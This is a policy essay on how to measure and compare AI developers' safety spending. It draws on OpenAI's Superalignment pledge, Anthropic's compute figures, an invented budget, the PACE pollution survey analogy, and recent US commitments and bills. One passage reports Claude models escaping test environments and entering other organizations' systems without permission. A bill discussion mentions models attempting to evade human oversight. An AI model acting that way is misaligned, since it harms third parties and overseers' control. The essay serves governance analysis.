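Safety training can also make a model worse at other tasks, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) compares two ways of training a model on human preferences. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) lowered the model's average score on a range of language tasks. The paper's method, which presents feedback to the model as text, raised the score moderately. The tax therefore depends on the training method, and a better one may avoid it entirely. The test used GPT-J, a small model from 2021, on a particular set of tasks, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

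The loss from devoting a given amount of computing to safety also depends on where the computing comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a developer that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking computing from customers worsens their current service, while taking it from capability research delays better models. In the simulations, committing early to a fixed safety share loses the developer little unless safety work also advances capability, as feedback training does. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and no developer's accounts were available to test it.

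### What developers have said about their safety share

#### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by that month, not to everything it would later use. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 over the next four years, it could have kept the promise with 20 units, or 2% of its use.

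Nobody gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20% either. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said the promise could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the computing in the fourth.

About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and the company disbanded the roughly 25-person team in May 2024. Tech Brew, a business newsletter, cites a *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If this is a share of chips, the share of computing power was even lower, because older chips do less work per hour.

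Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The company later described the pledge as covering AI safety in general, not just the Superalignment team. If so, computing power used by other safety teams would count toward the 20%, and feedback training might too. Without a definition of safety work and a record of who used which chips, outsiders cannot tell how far OpenAI fell short of the broader promise. The evidence that it gave the Superalignment team far less than 20% is much stronger.

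#### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements for developers to report, including how they divide their computing power. According to IT之家, Anthropic's published figures show that about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026 went to safety research. The share was about 12% when counting only the research and development based on AI.

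Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. They exclude work that advances both safety and capability, as well as the separate computing for safety filters, which is one of the easiest kinds of safety work to count. If joint work used another 20% of research computing, the safety share could range from the estimated 6% up to 26%, depending on how much of that work was for safety.

A single week may also be atypical, since one large training run could lower the percentage without any cut in safety research. Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes and plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes a company statement that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An evaluator can verify the hours that chips run, but still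 has to decide which projects count as safety research.

#### Money and staff

Computing power is also an incomplete measure of effort. Anthropic says safety research usually needs less of it than training a leading model, so a safety researcher may account for a far larger share of the payroll than of the computing. Epoch AI, a research organization, puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went on computing for research and development, $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, and $2.9 billion on staff. A measure of safety's share based on computing would leave out staff, who made up 30% of expenses.

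Epoch AI's breakdown has no line for safety, and neither do its figures for Minimax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

Counting people would capture safety work that uses little computing. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. This rough estimate depends on job descriptions, and an engineer who runs feedback training may spend much of the week on safety without having a safety job.

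#### Proposals for a common count

In November 2026 several researchers proposed rules that would make developers' figures easier to compare. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls for regular reports, checked by outside auditors, that separate AI research, safety research and service to customers. Under Dean and Larsen's plan for doing this, a developer would log every computing job with its owner, chips, code and data, convert different chips to a common unit, and sort the jobs into categories. It would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as having little effect on capability.

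Under their rule, any work that improves capability counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. All feedback training would almost certainly count as capability work. In their hypothetical report, 64% of computing goes to capability research, 4% to safety filters and 4% to research with little effect on capability. They estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, the margin of error is larger than either 4% share.

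Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much work as capability than too little. They want to slow AI progress by limiting capability research, and a developer could evade a looser rule by relabeling its projects. Counting this way makes sense for enforcing a limit, but the remaining safety share is then a minimum rather than an estimate of safety spending. If even narrowly defined safety work proves too hard to classify, they suggest counting it as capability work too.

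## Applying the survey's rules to an AI developer's budget

The PACE survey's rules were meant to estimate spending rather than establish a minimum, and an AI developer could try them on its own budget. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so this section offers an analogy using an invented budget and a draft form.

AI researchers have independently arrived at something like the incremental cost rule. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses the researcher Paul Christiano's term "safety tax" for the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one. The unaligned system is the baseline, like the dirtier furnace. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) treats safety investment as the number of training examples a company collects beyond a model's baseline level of safety. It also assumes that extra safety never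 makes the model less useful. Both works are theoretical and can assume a baseline, but a developer filling in a form would have to find one.

### An invented budget of $1,000 million

Suppose a developer spends $1,000 million in a year, including $50 million on separable safety work and $200 million on a training stage that makes a new model both more helpful and less willing to assist with dangerous requests. Without the safety aims, the stage would have cost $180 million. The extra $20 million covers people to write and rank answers to dangerous requests, and the computing needed to train on those answers.

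| Item | Cost ($ million) | Incremental cost rule | Primary purpose rule, stage judged commercial | Primary purpose rule, stage judged safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Pre-release testing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Interpretability research | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Training stage | 200 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Everything else | 750 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety spending | | 70 | 50 | 250 |
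| Share of budget | | 7% | 5% | 25% |

The separable work contributes 5 percentage points under either rule. The whole disagreement comes from the training stage, although its cost is known exactly.

Under the general instructions for the 2005 survey, a developer that judged the stage to be commercial would still report any part it could identify as safety work. Its figure would be 7% if it had kept separate records of the $20 million and 5% if it had not.

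### Changing the figure without changing the work

The developer could raise its reported safety share from 5% to 25%, without hiring anyone or running more tests, by describing the stage as "alignment" instead of "product quality". The share could also rise while safety work shrank. If the developer cut separable work to $30 million the next year, kept the same total budget and relabeled the stage, it would report 23%.

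Splitting the stage into two projects gives the developer more choices. If it books $180 million as product work and $20 million as safety training, the safety share under the primary purpose rule is 7%. If it also charges $60 million of shared computing to the safety project, that project costs $80 million and the share rises to 13%.

A company's stated mission makes purpose an even weaker test. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, the company's public benefit purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". A company with that purpose could argue that everything it does is mainly for safety, so the rule can only work if someone applies it project by project.

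The incremental cost rule is harder to manipulate, but the developer still chooses the baseline. Every $10 million the developer takes off the claimed cost of the ordinary stage adds one percentage point to the safety share. A claimed baseline of $150 million would give a safety share of 10%.

The percentage also depends on which costs the total includes. If $300 million of the invented budget went on serving customers and the developer left that out, the same $70 million would be 10% of the rest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, which implies operating costs of about $17.0 billion. Anthropic also reported a $72.4 billion expense from revaluing financial instruments. A hypothetical $1.2 billion in safety spending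 would be 7% of the operating costs but only 1.3% of those costs and the revaluation expense combined.

With operating costs of that size, the difference between 5% and 25% would be worth about $3.4 billion in six months.

### Draft questions

A form could avoid some of this by collecting the figures behind each rule instead of a single safety total.

1. What did you spend this year in total? Give separate amounts for research and development, serving customers, and everything else.
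2. What did you spend on each kind of separable safety work? Give pay, computing and contractors' fees separately.
3. List each training stage or research project that had both safety and other aims. What did each cost in full?
4. What would you have done instead without the safety aims, and what would it have cost? Describe this baseline and explain how you estimated it.
5. What main purpose did the people who approved the project write down beforehand?
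6. What income or savings did the safety work produce? Do not subtract them from your other answers.
7. For how many days did you pause training or delay a release for safety reasons?

For each amount, the developer could also tick "none" or "cannot estimate". The two options need separate boxes to avoid the confusion between zeros and blanks in the 1999 PACE data.

The hypothetical developer would enter $50 million under question 2, $200 million under question 3 and $180 million under question 4. Readers could calculate all three safety shares from these answers and see that they differ because of the training stage. Readers could not do this with plants' answers to the PACE survey.

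Question 5 makes it harder to relabel a project after the fact. It should also be easier for a developer to answer than it was for a factory, since the company fills in the form itself and can ask the people who approved the project. Question 7 covers lost output, which PACE missed, and is answered in days because an auditor can check them.

#### What to leave out

The instructions would need examples of spending that does not count:

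- general improvements in a model's abilities, even if a more capable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes
- repairs to ordinary faults that customers complain about
- workplace safety and office security
- lobbying and advertising about safety

Spending to protect a model from theft is hard to classify. It keeps the model away from criminals, but the company would guard such a valuable asset anyway. A separate box, like the one for product redesign on the PACE form, would keep this spending out of the main total.

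#### Estimating the baseline

The *2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) Survey Guidelines* let plants base an estimate on the figures in a supplier's investment proposal. Plants were also told to report a total even if they could not report its parts. An AI developer could likewise start its estimate from the internal proposal for a training run.

A developer can also measure the cost of the safety examples by training a small model twice, once with them and once without. A factory would not build a second, dirtier furnace to make the same comparison. If the examples took up 10% of the cost of the small run, the developer could apply that share to the $200 million stage and get the same $20 million. The share may change with model size, so the developer would have to repeat the test at several sizes.

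The question must also be about the cost of the stage, not the company's total cost. A developer that keeps all its chips busy would have spent the freed $20 million on something else, so its total spending would still have been $1,000 million. Comparing total budgets would therefore give a safety cost of zero, even though the developer gave up $20 million of other work.

#### Definitions, pilot and visits

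The definitions should stay the same for several years so that users don't have to rebuild the figures, as Becker and Shadbegian had to do for PACE. If a definition has to change, each developer could answer both the old and new versions for the same year. This would have been a heavy burden across the thousands of plants in PACE, but it would add little work for a handful of companies.

EPA ran a pilot when it redesigned PACE, and a survey of AI developers should also be piloted before any figures are published. As part of the pilot, every developer could read the same description of a training stage and classify its cost. If one company answers $20 million and another $200 million, the instructions need more work.

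Finally, engineers should visit each developer and make their own estimates from its computing records before seeing its answers. They should spend most of their time on built-in work, which the PACE pretest barely checked. In the invented budget, a 10% error in separable work moves the safety share by half a point, while a 10% error in the baseline moves it by 1.8 points, to 5.2% or 8.8%.

### Research and customers fall outside the PACE boundary

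The PACE survey excluded research and development, which is a modest part of a paper mill's work but most of an AI developer's, so a developer could not simply copy the survey's definitions. In the invented budget, the exclusion would remove interpretability research and the whole training stage, since training a new model is development. Only filters, monitoring and testing would remain, at $35 million or 3.5%.

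The other difficulty is that most AI safety work aims to prevent harm that occurs after release, when customers are using the model. Under PACE's rules, this work would be product redesign, which did not count as abatement.

Some AI harm resembles a factory's own pollution. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Work to contain models during testing would fit the PACE boundary well, but a survey form limited to such work would exclude filters that screen customers' requests.

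### A few companies with an audience

PACE covered thousands of plants, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI. With so few companies, one unusual answer can distort the average. If six developers each had the invented budget, and five reported 7% while the sixth reported 25%, the average would be 10%. Errors in opposite directions are also less likely to cancel out.

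Confidentiality is also harder to protect. Each of six companies could subtract its own spending from a published total and learn what the other five spent together. If two companies accounted for most of the total, each could estimate the other's spending fairly closely.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that having few companies to cover keeps the regulator's costs down and makes prompt reviews more likely, and that these companies can afford to comply. With so few developers, engineers could also visit each one every year. They would still depend on the companies for information, because developers know more about their systems than regulators do, and know it earlier.

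The larger danger is that publishing each company's figure encourages developers to report a high one. Plants answered PACE in confidence, but an AI developer can use a published safety share to attract staff, reassure customers and argue against regulation.

Investors may push the other way, because they could see safety spending as money lost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the share filing, concludes that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. This is one reader's judgment of the filing's tone and doesn't show that any number is false. But it suggests that the same company could prefer the 25% figure for the public and the 5% figure for its shareholders. A regulator could reduce both temptations by collecting the answers in confidence and publishing only what its own engineers had checked.

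### Pollution has a unit and AI risk does not

Plants reported some physical quantities in the PACE survey as well as their spending. In an example from the guidelines, a plant that generates 10 million gallons of wastewater a day and treats 60% of it on-site reports treating 2.19 billion gallons a year. Plants also listed the monitors that continuously measured gases such as sulfur dioxide. Regulators and researchers could then compare a plant's spending with its wastewater and gas emissions.

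The $10 million scrubber removes 500 tons of sulfur dioxide a year. If it lasts 20 years, the equipment costs $1,000 per ton removed, excluding interest and running costs. A plant that spent twice as much per ton would need to explain why. An AI developer that reports $70 million of safety spending has no equivalent of tons removed, so its spending can't be compared in this way.

California's SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions from their operations and energy use, according to Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026). The law was due to start taking effect in November 2026 and applies to AI developers that do business in the state. A developer can use a standard calculation to convert its electricity use into tons of carbon dioxide, but there is no comparable calculation for converting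 a model's behavior into an amount of risk.

Developers test for risk, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged their evaluations narrow and weak in validity, and their external reviews "far from independent". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that common safety measures work over the long term. It adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is delayed, spread across many people or hard to trace to its source. These features also make it difficult to tell afterward whether the investment worked.

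Even an accurate spending figure doesn't show whether the spending worked. A developer that spent $70 million on filters that users easily get around would look more responsible on the form than one that spent $40 million on filters that are hard to get around.

In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, raising the price of computing for every developer makes AI safer only if safety responds more strongly to a given percentage change in safety spending than to the same percentage change in performance spending. A good survey would measure both kinds of spending, but researchers would still need a measure of safety to apply the model's result.

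### What the White House accord makes countable

The most relevant commitments now in force are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. As Mascellino reports, they agreed that companies developing the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
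- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted. The last column of the table shows what each commitment could add to a count of safety spending.

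| Commitment | Deadline | What it could make countable |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | Staff, pay and computing time |
| Hire an outside auditor | December 31, 2026 | The auditor's fees |
| Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 | Planned controls, which a later count could check |
| Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place | January 31, 2027 | The cost of bringing controls up to the standard |
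| Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee | January 31, 2027 | Very little spending |

All of these costs are separable. A team has a payroll and an auditor sends invoices, so the companies will soon have clearer records of the safety spending that was already easiest to count. None of the commitments requires a company to publish those records or concerns the cost of built-in work such as feedback training.

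The new teams could also add to the relabeling problem. A developer that moves 40 existing testers into its internal safety team has met the commitment, and its count of safety staff may rise by 40 even though no new work is being done. A comparison between 2026 and 2027 should therefore classify the testers by the work they do rather than by the name of their team.

The outside auditors may be the most useful part, because they could act as the visiting engineers. Under the accord, they assess whether controls work, not what they cost. But an auditor examining a training stage will need many of the same records as someone assessing costs, so a company could ask its auditor to check the baseline as well, at little extra expense.

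It is unclear how much the companies will do. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", as industry self-regulation. The signatories left open the possibility of later laws, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

### Bills in Congress

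Several bills would make some of this compulsory, but any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that it would require independent safety audits and incident reports, protect whistleblowers, and block state laws on model development for three years. The two later introduced part of the plan as a separate bill, which would require audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

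The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *The Great American AI Act* (2026) also contains the proposal closest in form to PACE, a section on AI questions in federal surveys. The contents list places it among sections on labor-market data, so it probably concerns how employers use AI rather than what developers spend on safety. Still, a federal survey could keep a developer's answers confidential, which a company's public report cannot do.

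A different bill, H.R. 8094, would have the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure rules for large AI models. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, developers would have to describe their training data, their models' intended uses and known risks, and how they monitor and respond to incidents. These descriptions would show that a developer monitors its models, but not how much it spends on monitoring. One of the tests for coverage is whether training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would therefore need a reliable count of their total computing, which would help as the denominator when calculating the share used for safety.

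A single federal rule would also spare researchers from reconciling several definitions of safety work. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that AI companies want one federal standard instead of separate rules in states such as California and New York, though their aim is to simplify compliance.

Incident reports may be the closest equivalent to an emissions figure. PYMNTS describes a bill that would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight and unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Researchers could then compare incidents with spending, but a developer that spends more on monitoring will probably discover more incidents. If it doubled its monitoring and reported 30 incidents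 instead of 20, its models might be no more dangerous than before.
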